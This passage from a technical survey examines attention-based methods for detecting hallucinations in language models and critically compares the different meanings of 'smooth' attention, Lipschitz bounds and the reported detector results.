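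Their parametric knowledge score is meant to measure how much the model uses its memory. It rests on the common view that feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training. The researchers take a token's vector just before and just after one layer's feed-forward network and convert each into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A high score means the network changed the prediction a lot, though the change could involve grammar rather than a remembered fact.

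In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score in sound answers than in hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated answers, mainly in the later layers. ReDeEP selects the heads and layers most closely linked to hallucination and combines their scores:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

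where α and β are positive numbers fitted to labeled examples. One version scores each token and averages the results. Another compares whole passages of the answer with the source passages that get the most attention, using a separate model to judge how similar they are. The researchers tested both on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate source documents. The table compares their AUROC with that of the best of the rival methods in each case:

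| Model | Data | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by passage | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The advantage on RAGTruth is small. On Dolly, only the version that compares passages has a clear advantage, and some of that advantage may come from the extra model. Four of the weaker competing methods have results that are identical to the last digit for the two Llama 2 models, which looks like a copying error.

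A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative about attention. Sun and colleagues found the source passage that received the most attention during hallucinated stretches of Llama 2 answers, then used GPT-4o to judge whether it was the passage that revealed the conflict. GPT-4o judged that it was in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right place but failed to use the information. GPT-4o's judgment is a rough test, since a passage can be relevant without containing the exact detail, and the experiment covers one small model. Still, if most contextual hallucinations are like this, a detector that measures only the amount of attention will have trouble detecting them.

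Sun and colleagues also tested whether these components matter for writing sound text. They replaced the attention scores of 32 "copying" heads, which tend to pass on the tokens they attend to, with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of the sound answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and networks did. The model therefore relies on the copying heads, but such extreme changes can't show how often ordinary hallucinations start there. In a milder intervention, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened those networks whenever a token's hallucination score was too high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

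### Attention maps as graphs

Many questions have no source document, so a detector can't compare attention to the source with attention to the answer. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) introduces LapEigvals, a method that instead uses how attention is distributed over the whole text. It treats each attention matrix as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them.

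Graph theorists often study the Laplacian, a matrix that here equals D − A. A is the attention matrix, and D is a matrix with one number per token on its diagonal, namely the average weight the token receives from itself and all later tokens. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, and they usually take some work to compute. But the causal mask makes this matrix triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are just the entries on its diagonal. For token i,

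λᵢ = average weight that token i receives − weight that token i puts on itself

Suppose a text of three tokens has the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The first token receives an average attention of 0.77 and puts 1 on itself, so its eigenvalue is 0.77 − 1 = −0.23. The second receives an average of 0.25 and puts 0.4 on itself, so its eigenvalue is −0.15. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero because no later token can attend to it.

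The largest eigenvalues thus belong to tokens that receive a lot of attention from later tokens but attend little to themselves. This nearly describes an attention sink, except that the first token's eigenvalue can't be above zero because that token always puts all its attention on itself. Binkowski and colleagues suspected that hallucination is associated with bottlenecks in information flow. These eigenvalues are a weak test of that idea because they depend only on each token's attention totals, not on which tokens are linked. They also differ from measures of graph smoothness, which compare the internal vectors of linked tokens.

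For each head, LapEigvals keeps up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues. With 1,024 heads that can make 102,400 numbers, which a standard compression method reduces to 512 before a logistic regression classifies the answer. Binkowski and colleagues tested it on six sets of questions, ranging from 817 to 10,000 items, with GPT-4o mini deciding which answers were wrong. They trained on 80% of each set and tested on the rest. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, first with training and test questions from the same set, then with training on TriviaQA, a trivia collection:

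| Test questions | Trained on the same set | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.89 | – |
| HaluEval | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| CoQA | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| NQ-Open | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Scores for two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. A detector trained on one ordinary trivia set works well on others but fails on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. A detector trained on TruthfulQA scored no more than 0.63 on any other set. TruthfulQA is also the smallest set, so its scores are the least certain.

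LapEigvals did better than the other attention-based methods in most cases, but the comparison didn't include detectors that use hidden states or sample several answers. A version that used only the weight each token puts on itself already scored 0.77 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. The attention matrices cover both the question and the answer, so the classifier may partly learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. It would still be useful for a warning system, but researchers would learn less from it about what happens when the model writes a false answer.

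### A drop in influence before a false word

In vision-language models, the amount of attention to the image can be a poor clue to whether an object is hallucinated. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) examined descriptions of 500 photographs by the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the layers where attention to the image is strongest, this attention was about equal whether or not the object the model named was in the picture. In both cases the model focused on particular regions, as it did for a chair that was present and a bowl that was not.

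A large weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, combined each weight with its gradient. The gradient measures how much the model's error in predicting a given token would change if the weight changed slightly. Their saliency measure is

saliency = |attention weight × gradient|

added up over the heads in a layer and rescaled. A link scores low if the weight is small or if changing it would make little difference.

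In one description, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly mentioned wallpaper and then wrongly called something blue. The ordinary attention maps for the two words looked alike. The saliency map for "wallpaper" showed strong links to the words just before it and weaker links to more distant ones, whereas for "blue" the links to all the earlier output had nearly vanished. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5 and conclude that hallucination occurs when the model stops using what it has just written. Their main evidence is a set of example maps and a statement that the difference is statistically significant, so the measure is hard to compare with detectors evaluated by AUROC.

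The finding seems to contradict *PAS* (2025), which detects objects missing from the image by adding up the attention weight on the text written before the object's name. According to *PAS*, a high total suggests a hallucination because the model is relying on its own words instead of the image. Both could be right, since a word can receive a lot of weight and still have little influence on the prediction. The errors also differ somewhat, because *PAS* covers only objects and "blue" is a wrong color. Researchers would need to compute both measures on the same tokens to settle the matter.

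Zhang and colleagues built a two-part remedy. The first part draws a candidate token and calculates its saliency to the earlier output. If the saliency is below 60% of the recent average, the program rejects the candidate and draws another. If all the candidates fail, it uses the one with the highest saliency. The second part multiplies the attention from each new token to the most recent output by a little more than 1, for example 1.15.

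The table shows the effect on CHAIR scores in percent, where lower is better:

| Model and method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 48.0 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, stronger recent attention | 38.4 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, rejection of low-saliency tokens | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, both | 35.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unchanged | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, both | 19.3 | 5.1 |

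LLaVA's recall stayed at about 75%, so it didn't achieve this by mentioning fewer real objects. With both parts of the remedy, however, the 13-billion-parameter InternVL model still made mistakes in almost as many captions (45.2%, down from 45.4%), and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 12.7% to 14.0%. Doubling the attention to recent output, instead of increasing it by 15%, raised LLaVA's CHAIRi to 20.9%. The rejection step also takes extra time because it needs a gradient calculation for every candidate.

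### Whether attention explains an output

Researchers were arguing about how to interpret attention weights well before these detectors existed. Many had used heat maps of the weights to show which words led a model to its answer. To test this practice, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first checked whether words with high weights were also important by other measures, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word. The agreement was often weak. They then looked for different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged, either by shuffling the original ones or by searching for weights as different as possible, and often found some. If a model would give the same answer while attending to quite different words, a heat map of the original weights is a doubtful explanation of that answer.

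Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what one expects of an explanation, since attention weights can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. They also objected that the search altered the attention weights of a finished model separately for each example. The rest of the model had learned to work with the original weights, so finding substitutes doesn't show that training would ever produce them. When they used attention weights to guide a simpler network, the substitutes did poorly, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the words.

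*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides worked mainly with older text classifiers that had a single attention mechanism. A transformer has hundreds of heads in many layers, which makes any one heat map harder to interpret. The same paper describes a method for training models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. It also questions why people would use attention for explanations when gradient-based measures are available. Zhang and colleagues' saliency score is a compromise that uses both attention and gradients.

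In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend attention by separating the part of each matrix that affects the output from the part that doesn't. For instance, if two tokens have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other leaves the head's output unchanged. They argue that the first part has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory hasn't settled the dispute.

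A detector can work without an answer to this question, because it only needs the weights to vary reliably with hallucination. For example, some of Gemma's heads put less weight on unfamiliar names, and a detector could use this to flag invented facts even if the lower weight didn't cause them. Lookback Lens can also improve a text by choosing between continuations, without assuming anything about causes.

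A method that changes the attention weights does depend on attention being at least partly a cause of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that it is, since strengthening attention to recent output reduced hallucination in several models. But their method strengthens that attention at every step, whether or not saliency has fallen, so its success doesn't show that the drops in saliency caused the errors. A more direct test would restore attention only at the tokens where saliency drops, make an equal change at other tokens, and compare how many false words each change removes.

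## Five meanings of smooth attention

Testing whether unsmooth attention causes hallucination requires a measure of smoothness, but the literature uses "smooth" in at least five senses, and attention can be smooth in one and rough in another. The word can mean that the weights in a row of the attention matrix change little from one token to the next, or that they are all nearly equal. It can also mean that strongly linked tokens have similar vectors, or that the model's internal state changes gradually as it generates text. Mathematicians usually mean that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

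### Neighboring positions

Positional smoothness treats an attention row as a curve over the text. If the weights are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, in the order of the tokens, the simplest measure of roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbors:

R = Σⱼ (aⱼ₊₁ − aⱼ)²

R is zero if all the weights are equal, and every jump adds to it.

In *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that hallucinated tokens are associated with this kind of roughness. In their opening example, a document mentions South America's rainy season without giving any months, and a small Llama 2 model adds "December to March". The model's attention over the document had sharper peaks and more abrupt changes when it wrote "December" than when it wrote "rainy", which the document supports.

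Their main measure uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the row as a sum of waves. Slow waves rise and fall over long stretches of the document, and the fastest one alternates between neighboring tokens. Qi and colleagues remove the slow waves and calculate the size of what is left:

ρ = √(Σⱼ zⱼ²)

where zⱼ is the fast part of the weight at position j. Suppose we keep only the fastest wave. The row (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) consists of an average weight of 0.25 and an alternation of 0.15 up and down, so ρ is 0.30. The row (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has the same four weights but no alternation at all, so its ρ is zero.

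Qi and colleagues also try second differences, aⱼ₊₁ − 2aⱼ + aⱼ₋₁, which are zero wherever the weights rise or fall at a constant rate. Images need a different version because a patch also has neighbors above and below it. In a grid of 24 by 24 patches that a model reads row by row, two patches that touch vertically are 24 positions apart. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore put the weights back into the grid and take second differences horizontally and vertically.

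These measures depend on the amount of attention as well as its shape. Doubling every weight on the document doubles ρ, even though the shape of the curve stays the same. Qi and colleagues define ρ on the raw weights over the document, which don't add up to one because some of the weight falls on the model's own text. So ρ partly measures how much attention the document gets, which is close to what Lookback Lens measures. Cao and colleagues' formula likewise partly measures how much attention the image gets.

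Qi and colleagues give a simplified argument for why hallucination might make a row jagged. In it, a token's attention score depends on its topic, so if neighboring tokens often differ in topic, the scores and weights jump from one token to the next. With two equally common topics in random order, neighbors differ half the time, and with ten they differ 90% of the time. This explains how a document that mixes topics could produce a jagged row. But the sound and hallucinated tokens of an answer draw on the same document, so the argument alone doesn't explain a difference between them. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous account is still missing.

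A paper can also report "high-frequency" results without measuring attention rows. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) looks for rapid variation in the queries, keys and values of a vision-language model. Rapid variation in the keys doesn't necessarily produce rapid variation in an attention row, because the weights depend on how well each key matches the query.

### Flat and peaked rows

Many researchers call a row smooth if it is flat, and measure this with attention entropy:

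H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if one token has all the weight and ln n if n tokens share it equally. Its exponential gives a rough count of the tokens the head attends to, so an entropy of 1.39 corresponds to four tokens and 1.19 to about 3.3. The maximum grows with n, so a row late in a text can have a higher entropy than an early one just because the later row is longer.

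Entropy ignores the order of the weights, whereas positional smoothness depends on it. Four short rows are enough to separate the two:

| Attention row | Entropy (nats) | Sum of squared adjacent differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The two middle rows contain the same weights, so they have the same entropy, but one is three times as rough as the other. A detector based on entropy could not tell them apart.

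The last row is the roughest and the least flat, yet it may be a perfect lookup of a date the model needs to copy. Neither adjacent differences nor entropy can show whether the peak is on the right token. The uniform row is the smoothest by both measures, and in a long document it would be an extreme case of dilution.

Positional roughness also depends on whether the peak is at the edge of the sequence. If the 0.97 weight moves from the first token to the second, the curve has to rise and then fall, so R doubles to 1.84, while the entropy stays at 0.17.

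Averaging rows over heads can hide their roughness completely. Suppose one head has the row (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). Each row has an R of 0.27, but their average is uniform and has an R of zero. The measured roughness therefore depends on whether a researcher averages the rows first or, as Cao and colleagues do, calculates the roughness of each head and then averages the results.

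### Similar vectors for linked tokens

Graph smoothness concerns the tokens' vectors as well as the attention between them. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also treats attention as a graph of links between tokens. The causal mask makes these links one-way, so Noël first makes them symmetric by averaging the attention matrix A with its transpose, which is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

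W = (A + Aᵀ)/2

The next step is the Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the total of each row of W. If X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors, the roughness of the vectors on the graph is their Dirichlet energy:

E = Tr(XᵀLX) = Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs of tokens. A pair contributes a lot if the two tokens have a strong link and very different vectors, and nothing if they have no link or their vectors are the same.

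Suppose a text of three tokens has the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Making the matrix symmetric gives a link of 0.30 between the first and second tokens, 0.35 between the first and third, and 0.05 between the second and third. For simplicity, each token's vector is a single number here. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 1, the energy is 0.30 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.65. If all three are 1, the energy is zero. The attention matrix is the same in both cases, so graph smoothness depends on the token vectors as well as on attention.

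The energy also depends on the size of the vectors. Doubling the numbers to 0, 2 and 2 quadruples the energy to 2.6. Vectors tend to grow as layers add to them, so comparing raw energies between layers can mislead. Noël also divides the energy by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, which gives 0.325 in both examples. Noël calls this ratio the "smoothness index", although a higher value means rougher vectors. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses the opposite scale, on which values near 1 mean smooth vectors and values near 0 mean rough ones.

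The term "Laplacian" is just as confusing. Noël's Laplacian differs from the one in LapEigvals, which keeps the attention links one-way. Second differences are also called "Laplacians", but they compare neighboring positions and don't use a graph of attention links.

Perfect graph smoothness would be harmful. If every token is linked to every other, at least indirectly, the energy is zero only when all the vectors are identical, which is complete rank collapse. Some similarity between vectors might mean that the model has connected related words, but the formula has no threshold for how much similarity is too much.

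### Gradual change while writing

Smoothness over steps compares the model's internal state at one generated token with its state at the next. If hₜ is the vector at some layer when the model writes token t, a simple measure of roughness for a text of T tokens is the average change:

S = [1/(T − 1)] Σₜ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖

Vectors also change from layer to layer while the model processes a single token. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) keeps these two kinds of change separate, but other papers make them easy to confuse. For example, *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies a Fourier transform to what it calls a "temporal signal", but the signal consists of four vectors from each layer at one token position. A model with 32 layers therefore gives 128 points, all from the same decoding step.

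The measure ρ comes from one attention row at one step, so it captures how attention varies between positions in the document, although Qi and colleagues describe their results as showing how attention varies "over time". If a model had the same jagged row at ten consecutive steps, its attention would be rough across positions but constant from step to step.

Some researchers expect large movements in correct text too. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) averages the vectors over each step of a worked solution and examines how the average changes from one step to the next. It assumes that steps in correct reasoning can differ greatly as long as each transition is of a familiar kind, and that the first error appears as an unusual transition. S would not capture this distinction, because it counts a large but normal movement as roughness.

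In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the model's state after each step is its previous state plus an increment. The paper assumes that hallucination is a lasting condition, so the estimated probability that the reasoning has gone wrong should seldom change much in a single step. Hallucinated text has this smoothness too, so it can't be a sign of truth. Such gradual change also fits poorly with Akarlar's experiments, in which correct and hallucinated runs separated right after the first token.

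Attention and the feed-forward networks both change these vectors. The vector for "Paris" also differs from the vector for "in" for reasons unrelated to hallucination. A model stuck repeating one word would probably score as very smooth.

### Small changes in the input

Mathematicians measure input stability with a Lipschitz constant. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of C if C is the smallest number for which

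‖f(X) − f(Y)‖ ≤ C ‖X − Y‖

for every pair of inputs X and Y. With a constant of 3, changing the input by 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.03. A local Lipschitz constant describes only tiny changes around one particular input.

Self-attention has no finite constant that holds for all possible inputs, because larger vectors can make it more and more sensitive. Real transformers, however, rescale the vectors before attention, which keeps their length below some limit R. Using such a limit, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for one head with a causal mask and n tokens,

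C ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖B‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

Here V is the learned matrix that produces the values, and B combines the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The norm of a matrix, such as ‖V‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For long texts the bound is proportional to √n, so making a text four times as long roughly doubles the bound.

An extreme case shows where √n comes from. Suppose all n tokens put their entire attention weight on the same token, and V leaves vectors unchanged. If that token's vector moves by 0.1, all n outputs also move by 0.1. The total change, taken as the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.1 × √n, so the constant is √n, or 10 for 100 tokens. Each output still moved only as far as the input did. A constant that grows with text length can therefore reflect more outputs moving together, without any single output becoming less stable. This matters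 for hallucination because, after the last layer, only the vector at the final position determines the next token.

Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. They used two language models, Google's BERT and a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with random parameters. The constants grew roughly with the fourth root of n, so they roughly doubled when the text became 16 times as long. With inputs designed to be sensitive, the constants grew as √n, so the theoretical rate can't be much improved. For a text made of one vector repeated n times, the constant would be 1 at any length if V left vectors unchanged.

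The trained GPT-2 was an exception. Its constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the size of its vectors changed with the length of the text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, but it makes the fourth-root rule less general. Extending a rule from 100 tokens to documents of 10,000 would also be risky.

Castin and colleagues have another bound for extremely long texts that doesn't depend on n. But it contains the exponential of 2‖B‖R², and their measurements on BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖B‖R² is at least about 100, so the bound is astronomically large.

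### What the attention row adds

The bound from Castin and colleagues is the same whether a row is flat or peaked. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that depends on the weights themselves:

C ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖B‖ s)

P is the attention matrix, X contains the tokens' vectors, and s is the sensitivity of softmax in the most sensitive row. It measures how far the weights can shift when the scores change slightly. If p is the largest weight in a row and q the second largest, the sensitivity of that row is at most

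p (1 − p + q)

The formula gives 0.25 for the uniform row in the table above, 0.40 for both rows that mix 0.4 and 0.1, and only 0.04 for the row with 0.97. It happens to be exact for these four rows. The maximum is 0.5, when two tokens have half the weight each, because a small change in the scores then easily shifts weight from one to the other. If one token already has 97%, the same change barely affects the weights. If n tokens share the weight equally, the sensitivity is 1/n, which is tiny for a long text.

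Both the most peaked row and, in a long text, the flattest row are therefore stable in this sense. Input stability doesn't consistently rise or fall with either entropy or positional roughness. The row with 0.97 is the roughest of the four by adjacent differences, but its softmax is the least sensitive.

Peaked rows can still make attention as a whole more sensitive, because the bound also includes ‖P‖. Without a causal mask, ‖P‖ is 1 if every row is uniform, but it reaches √n if every row puts all its weight on the same token. Yudin and colleagues suggest that highly concentrated attention has a stabilizing effect, somewhat like an attention sink. This holds for the softmax term, but a sink shared by every token increases the term containing ‖P‖.

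Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on an image transformer using 5,000 photographs, and it was closer to the measured sensitivity than earlier bounds. They also trained image classifiers with a penalty on sensitive rows. On one test with deliberately altered images, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Another version of the penalty maintained accuracy on ordinary images and reached 15.5% on the altered ones. None of these experiments involved text or hallucination.

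An attention row isn't enough to determine how much the output moves, either, because that depends on the values. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, work this out for attention to earlier tokens. In the simplest case, where vectors are single numbers, the effect of a small change in the current token on the head's output is proportional to the variance of the values:

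Var = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)²

where v̄ is their weighted average. If a head divides its attention equally between tokens with the values 0 and 10, the variance is 25. If both values are 5, it is zero. Agarwal and colleagues use this to design a training penalty that makes language models more robust to disturbances in their input. They present it as a method for robustness, which is a different goal from truthfulness.

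### Why sensitivity doesn't prove hallucination

A model has to be sensitive to its input to give the right answer, so attention that responds to small changes does not necessarily cause hallucination. If someone changes "founded in 1998" to "founded in 2001" in a document, a faithful summary must change too, even though only one token is different. A model that wrote the same paragraph for every prompt would have a Lipschitz constant of zero and would hallucinate almost every time.

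Hallucinations can also be very stable, as with GPT-4o's persistent description of the Adam paper in the tests by Sun, Gai and colleagues. The model erred because it responded too little to the rest of the prompt, so greater stability would not have corrected its answer.

Even where sensitivity is harmful, a Lipschitz bound gives only the maximum change in the output. The actual change may be much smaller, and it still has to pass through the remaining layers and alter the ranking of the next tokens. If the right token has a logit of 2.0 and the best wrong one has 1.0, the right token still ranks first after a disturbance narrows the gap to 0.5. Replacing a word in a prompt also swaps one vector for a quite different one, and a local Lipschitz constant, which describes very small changes, isn't a reliable guide to changes of that size.

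In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) explicitly infer hallucination from sensitivity. They prove that a suitable change to the input can make an attention layer produce any chosen token's value, and conclude that hallucination is an inherent characteristic of language models. The change in their proof is large, though, since it replaces every input vector with that of the chosen token. Attention's output is then an average of identical values, so it is the same whether the weights are flat, peaked or jagged. The proof also applies equally to a token from a true answer. Their experiments show that people can deliberately provoke false answers, but that isn't evidence about why models make things up in response to ordinary questions.

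A theorem by Noël limits how much a disturbance to the tokens' vectors can change a linear function of them, and the limit depends on the disturbance's Dirichlet energy. This seems to connect graph smoothness with robustness, but a given disturbance changes the function's output by the same amount whether the original vectors were smooth or rough.

*HalluGuard* (2026) is more cautious about the causes. It distinguishes hallucinations that come from faulty knowledge from those that arise during reasoning, and uses the sensitivity of the whole decoding process to study how they develop. This sensitivity is a more promising place to look for a connection, because a small early disturbance could change the outcome of a long calculation. But it depends on much more than attention, since decoding involves every layer and every token chosen so far.

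Sensitivity could plausibly explain one kind of error, in which an irrelevant change, such as a different greeting, makes a right answer wrong. To test this, researchers could compare local constants at hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens in texts of the same length. The lengths need to match because sensitivity and hallucination might both increase with length for separate reasons, such as dilution. Researchers could then make attention less sensitive to irrelevant changes and see whether errors decrease while the model still responds to changed facts.

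### Smoothing the training labels

Label smoothing is a training technique with a similar name but a different object. Normally, training treats the actual next token as having a probability of 1 and every other token as having a probability of 0. Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the probability to the whole list of K tokens, so the targets become

actual next token: 1 − ε + ε/K

every other token: ε/K

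With ε = 0.1 and a list of 10,000 tokens, the actual next token has a target of 0.90001 and each of the others has 0.00001. These targets discourage the model from becoming too confident in a single continuation. Vaswani and colleagues used ε = 0.1 to train the original transformer and reported that this made the model less sure of its predictions but improved its translations.

Smoothed labels are targets for the model's final output, not for its attention rows. A model can have sharply peaked or flat attention whether or not it was trained with them. Label smoothing could affect attention indirectly, because training adjusts all the parameters together. But if it reduced hallucination, that wouldn't by itself be evidence for a link with smooth attention, since the benefit could come entirely from less confident predictions.

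## Tests of the link between unsmooth attention and hallucination

Researchers have tested several kinds of smoothness, mostly on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Some tests compare attention in accurate and hallucinated text, while others alter the model's internal calculations and count the remaining mistakes. The results seem contradictory, because hallucination is associated with jagged attention rows in one study, flat rows in another and peaked rows in a third.

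### Jagged rows and unsupported words

Qi and colleagues carried out the most direct test of positional smoothness. They began by turning their argument about mixed topics into a theorem about one attention head. If a text has K equally common topics in random order, two neighboring tokens have different topics with a probability of 1 − 1/K. If the topics' average scores are at least Δ apart, the squared difference between neighboring scores is at least (1 − 1/K)Δ² on average. Softmax then turns differences in scores into differences in weights. Two neighbors with a combined weight of m, whose scores differ by g, have weights that differ by

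m × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is a function that nearly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1. With a combined weight of 0.3 and a score difference of 1, the weights differ by 0.14. Adding up the squared differences over a row of n tokens gives

average roughness ≥ C (n − 1)(1 − 1/K) Δ²

where C doesn't depend on the number of topics.

The theorem is weaker than it looks. Going from two topics to ten multiplies the bound by only 1.8, and a higher minimum doesn't prove that the actual roughness goes up. The sum of squared differences can never exceed 2, which it reaches when one token in the middle has all the weight. C must therefore shrink as the text gets longer, which limits the bound's apparent growth with row length. The proof also assumes that neighboring tokens often share at least a fixed amount of weight, which is harder to satisfy in a long document.

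The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Qi and colleagues used RAGTruth and HalluRAG, a smaller labeled collection of answers to questions about supplied passages. They ran the answers through two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B and calculated ρ, the size of the fast part of the attention row, for each token and head. They calculated it separately for attention to the document and attention to the model's own earlier text, which gives 2,048 numbers per token in the smaller Llama. A logistic regression then estimated from these numbers whether the token was unsupported.

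Their filter removes most of each row. The fastest possible wave repeats every two tokens, and they kept only waves that repeat at least every 2.2 tokens or so. The table shows the average AUROC over the three RAGTruth tasks and HalluRAG, using the same kind of classifier for each measure:

| Measure of attention | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast waves | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
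| Second differences | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.849 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| Entropy | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.830 |

The fast waves outperformed the ratio from Lookback Lens by less than two percentage points. Second differences, the simplest measure of jaggedness in the table, did no better than the ratio. The fast waves had a larger advantage when the detector classified windows of eight tokens. For the smaller Llama, they scored 0.833, compared with 0.788 for the ratio. They also did better in all six tests where the detector was trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, by 0.2 to 6.4 points.

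Some of these differences may come from the scale of the numbers. Qi and colleagues also tested the variance of the attention weights, which scored only 0.60 to 0.69, although it contains nearly the same information as an unfiltered version of ρ, which did much better. These variances are tiny, and a logistic regression with standard settings penalizes the large coefficients needed to use them. If that explains the low score, a gap of one or two points between other measures is weak evidence of which contains more information.

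A comparison of fast and slow waves is less open to this objection. Qi and colleagues trained detectors on only the fast waves, only the slow waves, or the whole row. The detectors trained on fast waves did best for every model, and the other two kinds performed about as well as each other. So rapid variation between neighboring tokens seems to contain information that the rest of the row obscures.

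However, much of this information has little to do with the model's attention to the document. The smaller Llama's detector had an AUROC of 0.794 on RAGTruth when it used only the fast waves in the model's attention to its own earlier text, compared with 0.814 for attention to the document and 0.821 for both.

A more serious problem is that these scores don't show the direction of the effect. A classifier can have the same AUROC whether hallucinated tokens have rougher or smoother rows, as long as the rows differ. The signs of its coefficients would help to distinguish the two cases, but Qi and colleagues report only absolute values, which peak around layer 14 in the smaller Llama. A head with rougher rows for accurate tokens can therefore look just as important as one with rougher rows for hallucinated tokens. Both kinds may well exist, since Lookback Lens had already found heads with opposite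 signs. Qi and colleagues show example rows that fit their hypothesis, but a few rows can't establish the average direction in a model with 1,024 heads.

Their measure also doesn't distinguish jagged rows from peaked ones. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a document of 100 tokens. If all of that weight falls on one token, ρ is about 0.19, because a single spike contains fast and slow waves in equal amounts. If the weight instead alternates between 0.012 and zero along the whole document, ρ is only 0.06. A head that puts this weight only on the correct date therefore scores about three times as high as one with the most jagged pattern possible. Dividing ρ by the total weight on the document wouldn't fix this, since the total is the same in both cases.

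### Rough vectors on the attention graph

In 2025, Noël tested graph smoothness on three small models from the GPT-2 family, which date from 2019. Noël gave them prewritten statements, such as "Five is smaller than three", and recorded their attention and internal vectors, rather than having them generate hallucinations. This measures how a model processes a false sentence, which may differ from what happens when it produces one.

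Contradictions of this kind made the vectors rougher. Noël separates the vectors into patterns that vary slowly or quickly between linked tokens and calculates the share of energy in the faster patterns, called the high-frequency energy ratio. In the last layer of GPT-2, this ratio was 0.14 for true statements and 0.22 for contradictions. But semantic errors, which are false without contradicting themselves and include most ordinary factual hallucinations, were almost indistinguishable from true statements on this and the other main measures.

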